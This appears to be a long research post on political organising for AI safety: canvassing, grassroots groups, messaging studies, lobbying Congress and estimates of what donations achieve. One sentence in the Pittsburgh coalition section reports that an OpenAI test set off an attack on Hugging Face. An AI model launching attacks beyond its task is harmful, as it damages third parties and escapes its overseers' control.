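Smith then estimates that 100 motivated volunteers, each canvassing eight hours a day for two weeks and winning 0.3 votes an hour, would gain about 3,400 votes and raise the candidate's chance of winning by 13 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but few people would keep to that schedule. He reports that volunteers worked shifts of two to four hours in temperatures above 90°F and found it draining. If the same 100 people each worked three hours a day and won 0.1 to 0.3 votes an hour, his range for most canvassers, they would gain between 420 and 1,260 votes and raise the chance of winning by two to five points, which is still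 a lot for a group of friends.

It also assumes that the hundredth canvasser is as effective as the first. Smith thinks this is roughly true in a district of about a thousand blocks, and says that volunteers on the less promising corners won almost as many votes. But a commenter who had worked for the Greens in Brisbane, Australia, thought the party's data suggested that fewer than 100 volunteers had been enough to exhaust the gains from canvassing in inner-city areas. Australians have to vote by law, though, so canvassers there can't gain anything by raising turnout.

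For people who have other options, Smith ranks canvassing below donating and below messaging friends, which often brings in two to four votes in the first few hours. He thought a $3,500 donation was worth about 25 votes on the day Bores launched his campaign but only about four by June. Recruiting other canvassers can also be more effective than canvassing alone. One commenter sent about 20 messages and got seven friends to canvass with him, some of whom put in more hours than he did.

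Another commenter pointed out that Smith's model shows how little volunteer time it might take to change the odds of a race, but not how much good the winner would do or what the volunteers would otherwise have done with their time. A student may have little of value to give up in June, but a researcher who spends 750 hours on a campaign gives up more than four months of full-time work to change the odds by one percentage point.

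### Local groups and Humans in Control

Campaign volunteers disperse after election day, and the next candidate has to recruit them again. Vael Gates, a researcher, founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to build a more permanent base of people who want limits on AI. In August, Gates handed over to Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and has worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. According to Humans in Control (2026), running a grassroots organisation for several years required someone with his experience.

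Humans in Control uses what organisers call a snowflake model, in which paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who each recruit and lead a team. This lets a small staff support many volunteers, and volunteers are probably less likely to leave if a friend leads their team. The model depends on leaders who will keep working without pay or close supervision, and the organisation says it is too early to know whether its own leaders will.

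It has two legal arms: a 501(c)(3) for public education, training and local chapters, and a 501(c)(4) for work aimed at candidates. It accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. Many people who worry about AI work at these companies, so a full ban would have shut out likely supporters. The rule is less likely to satisfy critics who distrust any industry money.

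Humans in Control also plans student chapters on four campuses, starting with the University of Virginia, and expects to give each about $2,000 at first. Unlike the policy group at George Washington University, these chapters will campaign for a position. Students will host talks and film screenings and contact their representatives. The chapters can't use the money to support candidates because it comes from the 501(c)(3).

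The organisation's own list of ways it could fail is unusually frank:

- In-person groups may grow too slowly to matter in 2028.
- People may care about present harms from AI without wanting to organise around loss of control.
- The organisation may not earn trust across party lines.
- Volunteers may push for policies that don't reduce the risks it worries about.
- Politics or the technology may change in ways it didn't expect.
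- Grassroots pressure won't be enough without policy work, technical work and diplomacy.

The worry about party lines has a recent precedent in Humans First. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a March 2026 meeting in New York where the group brought together an ally of Steve Bannon and an organiser from the Sunrise Movement, which had opposed Trump. A month later, Humans First relaunched as a movement of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the group had recruited her to help it reach conservatives. She may do that well, but the group is no longer the cross-party project its founders announced.

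### How PauseAI runs its groups

PauseAI has volunteers in dozens of cities and is more open than Humans in Control about its most radical aim, an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. Its guide for local organisers recommends starting with a partner and a written plan that includes specific numbers, such as ten volunteers, 50 letters to congressional offices and three articles in the local press. Organisers then recruit friends, climate groups, unions and students, and meet each newcomer one-on-one to agree on a specific job. Group meetings last about an hour and end with everyone saying what they will do next.

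PauseAI US relies on volunteers for much of the work that paid staff do at Humans in Control. It asks the leaders of its local groups for five to ten unpaid hours a week. This makes a chapter cheap to start, but the chapter then depends on one or two people who also have jobs or exams. The guide's advice to give each member a defined role seems sound, since someone else can then take over when the founder leaves.

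A movement that recruits in public can't choose everyone who joins. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Local leaders should decide in advance who will watch the group's chat and how to respond if a member starts talking about violence.

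### What to say about AI

Canvassers and organisers have to decide how much to talk about extinction. In a randomised trial in March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100 on the trial's index, compared with 58 for job loss and 100 for environmental harm, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The researchers measured some actual behaviour as well as stated intentions, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

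*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that existential risk was the weakest. Messages about jobs and children did best, whereas job loss was middling in the British trial. Both studies suggest not leading with existential risk, but an organiser would have to test locally to find out what works best. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included plans for experiments in the United States as well, but the March trial covered only Britain.

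Neither study measured votes. Smith's account suggests that the most persuasive message in a primary may have little to do with AI. One fellow canvasser's quickest success came from telling Democrats that one of Trump's biggest donors was helping to pay for $10 million of attacks on Bores, which took about thirty seconds and worked on half a dozen people. It also turned an argument about AI into an argument about Trump, which a group that wants Republican allies can't do often without putting them off.

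Canvassers can lead with concrete harms and still talk about extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The New York volunteer more or less took this approach, starting with jobs and mentioning loss of control later.

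### Who the movement should include

Transformer argues that AI safety needs many more members from outside its usual circles. A march past AI company offices in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. PauseAI's largest protest, in London a month earlier, drew about 300. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the data centre project did not go ahead.

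Alex McCoy, who worked on left-wing outreach at Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape the result. On this view, AI safety advocates should ally with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that, until recently, PauseAI was almost the only AI safety organisation building coalitions or doing activism.

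Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He expects a coalition formed around everyone's complaints to drop the issue of existential risk, because the policies that draw crowds, such as halting data centres, would not prevent it. He also fears that a badly run movement would damage AI safety advocates' credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

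Some of what Leicht fears has already happened on a small scale. PauseAI organised the London protest with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he believes AI threatens humanity's survival. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and did not want to support the general hostility to big technology companies that he sensed there.

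Still, Leicht's argument is stronger against a single mass movement than against alliances on particular bills. A group that wants safety testing can join parents who want protections for children when a bill contains both, and stay out of campaigns it thinks are mistaken. Organisers have to tell their members which alliances are limited to particular bills, or they will lose people like Hazelden.

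### Public dislike of AI and the 2028 primaries

Most Americans now have doubts about AI, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In March 2026, 55% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. When Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and 39% said more harm, up from 31% a year earlier. Many of the people in the larger majorities probably have mixed feelings and would not change their vote over AI.

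Few voters seem to rank AI as their top issue. A commenter on Seth Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cited a poll in which a third of voters named the economy as their most important issue and 7% named immigration, while AI did not make the list. When asked which party they agreed with on AI, 51% either didn't care or saw no difference. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) treated Bores's race as a test of whether they do. He lost to Micah Lasher, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), but a primary with several candidates and millions of dollars in attack advertising can't show how much voters cared about one issue.

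Herd nevertheless wants people who worry about AI to focus on the next presidential election, because he argues that a president could slow AI development without waiting for Congress. Since the public dislikes AI, he expects every nominee to sound cautious about it by the general election, so voters who want a president whose caution is sincere will have to choose one in the primaries. Both parties' nominations are open in 2028, which leaves advocates until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates.

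Humans in Control has built its plans around the same election. It is recruiting in states likely to vote early, where its volunteers will go to campaign events and ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. It hopes the winner will take executive action in early 2029. In the longer run, it wants an international agreement not to build superintelligent AI without strong evidence that humans can control it.

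This plan does not depend on AI being anyone's top issue. A candidate who hears the same informed question at five small events has a reason to work out an answer, even if few votes depend on it. The plan also relies less on persuading voters early, an effect that tended to fade in the general-election experiments. Candidates may not keep promises they make at these events, so volunteers will need to record who said what.

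Herd conceded to the commenter that AI matters little to most voters now, but he thinks job losses or a serious incident could change that quickly. Another commenter doubted that advocates could get an unknown candidate elected in two years, since prediction markets implied at least an 80% chance that the next president would be one of ten to 20 well-known politicians. This commenter said that JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, but tends to dismiss safety concerns, and that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposes a moratorium on data centres but considers AI a bubble. The commenter thought two years was long enough for the front-runners to learn more about AI, which makes persuading them look more promising than backing an unknown candidate.

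## Meeting members of Congress and their staff

Anyone who wants to persuade politicians already in office can ask for a meeting. Meetings cost little and can happen at any point in the election cycle. Researchers on visas can ask for them too, because the restrictions on foreign nationals apply only to elections. People who speak for a 501(c)(3) need to be more careful, because asking an office to support a bill counts towards the organization's lobbying limit.

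### Getting the meeting

Constituents should start with their own representative and two senators. In a survey of congressional staff about scheduling meetings, one House scheduler wrote that constituents "take top priority over any other type of request", according to Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do’s and Don’ts* (2014). The survey was run by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. Someone who wants to meet with another office, such as a committee chair's, should bring a person who lives in that district.

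The MIT Communication Lab, which coaches scientists for meetings with members of Congress, warns against asking members to act on a bill that is before a committee they don't sit on. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, reviewed the literature on constituent contact and talked with ten current and former congressional staff. The team advises approaching members who are undecided, and notes that junior members tend to pay more attention to constituents.

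*Meet with lawmakers*, a guide from the American Geophysical Union, suggests phoning the office for the name of the staffer who covers the issue. A short email to that person requesting a meeting should give the sender's home town, job, topic and preferred dates.

Many offices won't answer at first. Neblo (2025) told a House committee that 22% of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He thinks the true figure is about one in seven, but even this regularly overwhelms staff. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British legislators for the nonprofit ControlAI, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she followed up relentlessly, and that nobody got angry and some people thanked her.

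The meeting can take place in Washington, by video or at the member's local office. The founder of a small coalition in Pittsburgh recommends going to the local office in person, where a meeting can often be arranged within a week. Senators' AI staff work in Washington, so a meeting at a senator's local office is mainly a way to get an introduction to them. A trip to Washington probably adds little. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill*, 97% of staff said a constituent's visit to the Washington office had some or a lot of influence on an undecided member, and 94% said so of a visit to the local office.

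Visitors will usually meet a legislative assistant, or a legislative correspondent, who ranks one level lower. The legislative director and the chief of staff rank above both. Titles can mislead, because some members rely on an intern or a fellow who knows the subject. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get better access, using 191 congressional offices.

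### Fifteen minutes with a generalist

MIT Communication Lab tells scientists to expect 15 to 30 minutes, possibly in a hallway, with someone who may also cover education and agriculture. The staffer can learn quickly but has little time to invent policy, and mostly decides which requests to pass on to the member. AGU's running order fits into a quarter of an hour:

1. Introduce everyone briefly and thank the office for something the member did recently.
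2. State the request.
3. Explain why it matters to this member and this district.
4. Listen, and answer questions.
5. Leave a handout and thank the staffer.

The request has to be something the office can do, such as voting for a bill, cosponsoring it, or signing a letter to colleagues or to the committee that sets spending. For example, a visitor could ask the member to cosponsor the House bill that would let regulators shut down a dangerous AI system, rather than to take AI risk seriously in general. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, lists several AI safety groups among that bill's supporters. The visitor could mention them, since staff often want to know who else supports a bill.

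García Martínez found that 80–85% of the British legislators she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. They have no reason to believe a stranger who says AI could cause human extinction, so she starts by handing them the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and lets them read the signatories' names. When some suspect the executives of hyping their products, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google to speak about the risks.

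She avoids words such as "AGI" and "frontier systems", and keeps comparisons short because the conversation can easily get stuck on them, for example on how engineers test bridges. Legislators also have to be able to repeat the argument, since a colleague may ask why they support a campaign, and hearing a compelling pitch from nice people isn't a good enough reason.

The handout should fit on one page and contain the request, the main reasons, any local connection and a contact. In a survey cited in the AI Safety Camp review, 94% of offices found a one- or two-page summary helpful. A visitor proposing a new law should also bring a short draft of it.

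The visitor should email the same day to thank the staffer, repeat the request and answer any unanswered questions. After that, the visitor should try to be useful to the office, for example by explaining an incident in the news, introducing a technical expert, or returning every few months with an update. Sending links isn't enough. A House legislative director complained to the Congressional Management Foundation about emails that forward a video and ask only "is this true".

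### Akash Wasil's meetings in 2023

In spring 2023 Akash Wasil was working on policy at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the extinction statement. He wanted to know what Congress would think of ideas such as licensing advanced AI systems, and found that hardly anyone in AI governance had talked to congressional staff. He asked 10 to 20 people whether he should talk to them. Most thought the work was important but weren't sure he should do it, several encouraged him, and one prominent person told him not to.

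He went anyway, and held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June. He described them under a pseudonym in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath. A short mass email to technology staffers got him a surprising number of replies. He had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most had no firm view and were glad to have someone answer basic questions.

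Few of the people Wasil met planned to do anything. Many said they were worried and were glad someone else was working on the problem. About one office in ten was considering its own AI legislation or a central role in someone else's bill. Wasil counted only about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. He thinks finding them was most of what the trip achieved.

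He regretted not carrying a one-page summary until halfway through, since the policy paper he was working on ran to more than 20 pages. He also regretted having no draft legislation, which staff kept asking for. He had mentioned loss of control as part of a longer list of dangers, and would now emphasize it more.

Wasil's response rate may be hard to repeat. In 2023 AI had just become a pressing topic, and few offices had a position on it. Staff now hear from many more people. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to figures quoted in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026).

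### ControlAI in Britain and Washington

ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked them to sign a statement that repeats the extinction warning and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. One in three signed, although staff and legislators had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

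The statement had 125 signatories by May 2026, and the conversion rate had risen to about 48.5%, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026). That rate excludes anyone who already supported the campaign or signed without a meeting. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found that it, with about three staff, was among the fastest at recruiting legislators. They disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

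Better briefings probably don't explain the whole increase. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing colleagues, and legislators found it easier to join people they trusted. A new group can reasonably expect, at best, the early rate of one in three.

ControlAI's British subscribers also sent legislators more than 10,000 emails, to which lgonza attributes about five to ten signatures. That is roughly one signature for every one or two thousand emails, compared with one for every two meetings, though the emails may also have made some legislators more willing to meet.

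ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met with 18 members of Congress and with staff from more than 90 offices. ControlAI says it has also helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It does not report signatures for the United States, and the British signing rate probably won't carry over, because most meetings in Washington are with staff, who can't sign for the member they work for. In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with legislators themselves, about a third of them members of the House of Lords, who are not elected.

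### A coalition in Pittsburgh

A volunteer with no technical background started the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026 and runs it from home, spending two to six hours a week on it. He wanted to recruit at least 15 local organisations before approaching Congress. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union joined early, but recruitment then slowed.

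Other advocates urged him to start lobbying anyway, and the small coalition proved credible enough. The first staffer he met, in a House member's office, was already worried and had been urging the member to take the risk more seriously. The member kept replying that he needed evidence that his constituents considered it a top priority. Unlike a researcher from a Washington think tank, a local coalition can provide that evidence.

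The founder asked the member to work towards an international treaty and to introduce a non-binding resolution in favour of one. Some time later, an OpenAI test set off an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The founder sent the office articles and analysis, which led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant for AI, who wants to stay in touch.

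The coalition's work has not yet led to a law or even a public statement from the member. The founder thinks others could start from nothing and get a first meeting in about a month if they avoid his mistakes. That seems plausible, but he has built a relationship with only one office, whose staff were already sympathetic. A month would be harder to achieve with an office that saw AI mainly as a source of jobs.

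### Research or advocacy

The Center for AI Policy focused entirely on Congress. It opened in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience, and grew to ten staff by January 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, gave three reasons for choosing Congress. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Joe Biden's order on AI. Federal law can override state legislatures and courts. And Congress rarely repeals its own laws, so a law it passed would still apply when AI became more dangerous.

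In under two years, the centre held 406 congressional meetings. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe attributed to an unusually unproductive Congress. He wouldn't name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered.

In spring 2025 he argued that the AI safety movement was giving this kind of work far too few resources. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed. He reasoned that a good policy idea won't spread by itself, because the companies it would restrict will fight it and legislators may never hear of it, whereas a good technical idea can, because developers want AI that follows instructions.

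He illustrated the second problem with invented numbers. A staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 competing proposals per topic, has one hour a year for each proposal. Interruptions cut that to 20 or 30 minutes. This helps explain why a report that nobody brings to the office goes unread.

Green-Lowe also modelled the movement's influence as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If either is close to zero, so is the movement's influence. This is a good argument against having no advocates, but it doesn't establish the right ratio of researchers to advocates, which depends on how much one more person would add in each role. Some work involves both research and advocacy. For example, the staff who asked Wasil for draft legislation needed someone to have researched and written it.

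Some people would prefer to wait because they aren't sure which policies would help, or because the movement lacks experienced politicians. Green-Lowe replied that modest measures, such as outside audits of the most advanced models, are clearly better than nothing, and that people learn advocacy by doing it. His argument is strong for audits, but it would be harder to make for a treaty or a ban, where a mistake could do more harm.

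García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money and people, but wouldn't emphasize the ratio much. She calls research a necessary first step and uses a lot of it in her briefings. She also rejects the idea that technical people are bad at advocacy, since some of her best colleagues have research backgrounds.

Others worry that clumsy newcomers will damage relationships that took years to build. Wasil thought this fear was reasonable but that people in Washington had taken it too far, discouraging newcomers instead of advising them.

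Green-Lowe announced in 2025 that the centre's traditional funders had turned it down and that it would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found new money. He warned that closing would hurt its relationships in Congress and make things harder for whoever came next. Every group that lobbies by building relationships runs this risk, which is a reason to secure a few years of funding before promising a congressional office regular help.

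### What staff say and what legislators do

Nearly all congressional staff say that in-person visits from constituents would influence an undecided lawmaker. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) puts the share who expected some or a lot of influence at 99% in 2004, 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015. Slides from the foundation show that 54% expected "a lot of influence" from a constituent's visit, compared with 7% for a lobbyist's. The foundation surveyed staff nine times between 2004 and 2016, according to Roll Call's *Report Shows ‘Untapped Power’ of Constituent Advocacy* (2017).

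Experiments are a better test, and two of them support the staff's view. For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Bergan (2009) randomly chose which New Hampshire state legislators would get emails from volunteers supporting an upcoming bill. Those chosen got about three emails each, and their support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher than that of the other legislators, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence.

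In the Michigan experiment that Bergan ran with Rick Cole, a consulting firm phoned voters in 2011, described an anti-bullying bill and connected those who supported it to their legislator. The researchers set a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls for some legislators and none for others. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the calls raised support in the final vote by 11 to 12 points, and that higher targets made no detectable difference.

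Professional lobbying did worse in four experiments that Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) describe in *The Limits of Lobbying*, which involved three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who knew many legislators briefed randomly chosen ones in person on veterans' bills, and a staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave others the same information. In a northern state, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

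| Experiment | Contact | Outcome | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | About 3 emails from volunteers | Vote | +20 |
| Michigan, 2011 | Calls from constituents | Vote | +11 to 12 |
| Southern state, 2016 | Briefing by a citizen advocate | Cosponsoring | −1.2 |
| Southern state, 2016 | Briefing by a caucus staffer | Cosponsoring | +4.0 |
| Northern state, 2016 | Emails from a college's lobbyist | Supportive tweet | −1.4 |
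| Northern state, 2017 | Emails and letters from the same lobbyist | Supportive tweet | −0.9 |
| Northern state, 2018 | Email from a trade association president | Supportive tweet | 0 |

None of the lobbyists had an effect distinguishable from zero. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust information from a nonpartisan staffer more than the same information from an advocate. Their results support this only weakly, because the staffer's four-point effect had a standard error of 3.1 and could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found an effect of about five points, which makes the conclusion more believable.

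The tweets are a poor test because almost no legislator tweeted about these programmes, whatever the lobbyist did. The veteran's result is stronger evidence. He met in person with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, on bills he knew well, and they were no more likely to cosponsor. An AI researcher who flies in to brief a representative from someone else's district seems more like him than like a constituent.

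The surveys and experiments both found that constituents have more influence than lobbyists. They differ on how much any contact achieves, for several reasons. The foundation asked staff about undecided lawmakers, and many bills have few of them. "Some influence" could mean no more than a line in a memo. Staff also have a reason to tell pollsters that they listen to voters. The experimenters counted public acts late in the process, after sponsors had mostly settled the text, so they would have missed a lobbyist who got one clause changed in a draft. They also tested only one or two contacts, while lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships that last years.

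Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others that suggests relationships matter in lobbying. Lobbying staff over dinner raised their legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but the same lobbying in the capitol building had no effect.

The encouraging results may not carry over to Congress. A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so three emails stand out, whereas members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. Bergan also expects smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues, and AI has become more publicised and polarising since super PACs began spending millions on it.

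*Writing Your Representatives* tries to adjust for the difference in scale. Its model implies that it would take about two million messages to change the outcome of one vote in Congress, with a plausible range from 810,000 to 17 million, so ControlAI's 195,000 messages would have roughly a one in ten chance of doing so. This estimate is generous because the model assumes that people wrote the letters themselves and aimed them at a particular bill.

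Template messages may also be less effective than they used to be. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which a higher volume of messages had no effect on responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. The AI Safety Camp team also favours personal letters, and cites a staff survey in which fewer than 50 such letters were enough for most offices to consider a request if the member was undecided.

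The team's main historical example is the 1985 bill to fund the clean-up of toxic waste. The House was on course to pass a weak version until the Sierra Club, an environmental group, mobilised its members in more than 200 districts for five months. A stronger bill then passed 391 to 33. The House had easily passed a similar bill the year before, so the campaign probably did more to revive existing support than to create new support. Constituents who care about AI may likewise help most with a bill that members of Congress already like but see no reason to hurry.

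### How meetings go wrong

Visitors often describe a huge problem and then run out of time to suggest what to do about it. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through to ask what he could do, since he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now mentions next steps early. Scientists may be especially prone to this mistake because a conference talk can end with the findings.

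Some advocates mistake politeness for agreement. Staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, and Wasil notes that nobody was going to tell him he had wasted their time. Green-Lowe says that even unwelcome groups can get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because refusing would cause more offence. An introduction to a colleague, a draft sent for comment, an unprompted question weeks later or a public commitment is a better sign of interest than a meeting.

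People quickly stop following when a visitor gives too much technical detail. García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe on a member of Congress who didn't know that humans can't simply read how a language model works, and on a district office director who asked for something to explain what a data centre is. Neither would follow a visitor who started with a bill's compute threshold. That detail belongs in an attachment for the few offices that are drafting legislation.

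Advocates also insist on too much. García Martínez advises them to decide beforehand which parts of a proposal they can't give up, and to let the office change the rest. She warns against changing the argument itself to suit each party, because legislators talk to each other and will stop trusting someone who tells them different things.

Finally, advocates lose contacts when staffers leave. Wasil's trip produced about four strong allies, so he would have lost about half of them if two had left. Advocates leave too, as most of the Center for AI Policy's founding volunteers did within months. A group can protect itself by getting to know two people in each office, keeping notes for successors, and asking departing staffers to introduce their replacements. Groups that met staff in 2026 will need to do this soon, because members who lost in November will close their offices in January 2027,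 and many of their staff will look for work elsewhere in Congress.

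## Giving directly to a candidate

Citizens and green card holders can also try to change who sits in Congress by giving money to a candidate. This takes a few minutes online, and dozens of people at AI companies gave the legal maximum to at least one campaign in 2025 and 2026. It's much harder to estimate what such a gift achieves. One analyst in the AI safety community tried to do so in detail before Alex Bores's House primary in New York, and his numbers can now be roughly checked against the primary's result.

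### How a contribution works

Donors can give the full $7,000 on the same day, but the campaign can't spend the general-election half on the primary and has to return it if the candidate loses the primary. One donor to an earlier candidate waited nine months to hear from the campaign about a refund, and advised people giving to Bores to set a reminder for September 2026.

Democratic campaigns usually take donations through ActBlue, an online platform that keeps about 4%, or $280 of a $7,000 gift. A bank transfer avoids the fee but can take more than a day to arrive.

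A day's delay matters at the start of a campaign, because candidates often announce how much they raised in the first 24 hours. Politicians and unions look at that total before endorsing, since they don't want to waste an endorsement on a candidate who can't win. Erik Bottcher, one of Bores's rivals, had raised $683,000 on his first day, a record for New York State, and Bores's supporters wanted to beat it. The end of each quarter is a similar but less important deadline, so a gift on 31 December helps a candidate more than one on 1 January.

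A campaign learns a donor's name and job but not the reason for the gift. AI safety advocates therefore asked people to give through links with a code that showed the campaign who had referred them. A candidate who sees a hundred such gifts knows that this group of supporters exists and what it cares about. Donors who forget the link can phone the campaign or leave a message with the donation.

### The October 2025 estimate for Bores

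On 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign, an analyst who had written about political donations for several years published a long case for supporting him. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated that an extra $85,000 that day would raise it by one percentage point. His calculation had five steps:

1. He guessed that Micah Lasher would get about 35% of the vote, Bores 25% and Bottcher 15%, with a lot of uncertainty. In simulations based on these guesses, Bores lost by less than one percentage point 1.45% of the time. With about 90,000 voters, that meant a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
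2. He assumed that $300 of advertising would gain one vote. His usual figure for a quiet primary was $100, which he tripled because this race would be well funded and advertising in New York is expensive.
3. An extra $300,000 would then gain 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 points, or about $190,000 per point.
4. Early money also attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. He counted a dollar given on the first day as 2.5 dollars given in 2026, and a dollar given later in 2025 as two. This cut the price of a point to about $75,000 on the first day and $95,000 afterwards.
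5. A strong start might provoke the AI industry's super PAC into spending more against Bores. He reduced the value of donations by 10% for this, which brought the prices to $85,000 and $105,000.

The first step is easy to check with simpler arithmetic. If the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 points, there is a one in 30 chance that it will be under one point. If Bores also has a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two, and an even chance of coming second if he does, his chance of losing by less than one point is one in 90, or 1.1%.

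The second step is much less certain. The analyst said he had no good source for $100 a vote and relied on his own intuition and on figures experts mention casually. He thought $300 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In a close general election he would have used $2,500, because most voters there have already chosen a party.

He then had to say what the seat was worth. Bores might steer money towards AI safety in a large spending bill, improve the AI provisions in other bills, or sponsor a major law if Congress became willing to pass one. He might also rise further, with perhaps a 4% chance each of becoming a senator or a cabinet official. The analyst turned this into a single number by multiplying four guesses:

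- Wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would change the probability of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points.
- Congress accounts for 10% of what the government does about AI, weighted by importance.
- Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- The total should be doubled, because about half of his expected impact would come outside Congress.

The product is 0.02%, so on this estimate electing Bores would reduce existential risk by one part in 5,000.

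### What $7,000 buys

If someone gave the full $7,000 on the first day, the first $3,500 would raise Bores's chance of winning by 0.041 percentage points at the analyst's rate. The second $3,500 couldn't pay for primary advertising, but it would still count towards the first-day total. The analyst attributed about 60% of a first-day gift's value to the signal that total sends, so the second $3,500 would add 0.025 points. Together, the two halves would add 0.066 points, or about one chance in 1,500 of changing who won. The donor would also probably get half the money back, so the expected cost would be $4,200.

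Multiplying by the value of the seat gives a reduction in existential risk of about one in 7.6 million. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving roughly a thousand lives for $7,000, not counting future generations. Donors should examine the assumptions closely because the result is so favorable.

The weakest claim is that Bores would make Congress 2% better, because no data bear on it. The table shows the results if that figure is ten times too high, and if votes also cost ten times as much as the analyst thought. The last column gives the cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. One commenter had seen $100 million used as the cutoff for a good bet.

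| Assumptions | Added chance of winning from $7,000 | Reduction in existential risk | Cost per 0.01 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's own | 0.066 points | 1 in 7.6 million | $4.25 million |
| Bores improves Congress by 0.2% | 0.066 points | 1 in 76 million | $42.5 million |
| A vote costs $3,000 | 0.0066 points | 1 in 76 million | $42.5 million |
| Both | 0.0066 points | 1 in 760 million | $425 million |

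The argument for donating still holds if it contains one large error, but not if it contains two. It also assumes that Bores would be better than whoever else won. One commenter doubted this after reading posts in which Bores called safety "the pro-innovation position" and praised New York's funding of an AI research lab. The commenter wants governments to ban frontier AI development until someone knows how to make it safe, and feared that Bores would resist a ban more firmly than an average Democrat. For a donor who wants such a ban, electing Bores might even be worse than electing someone else.

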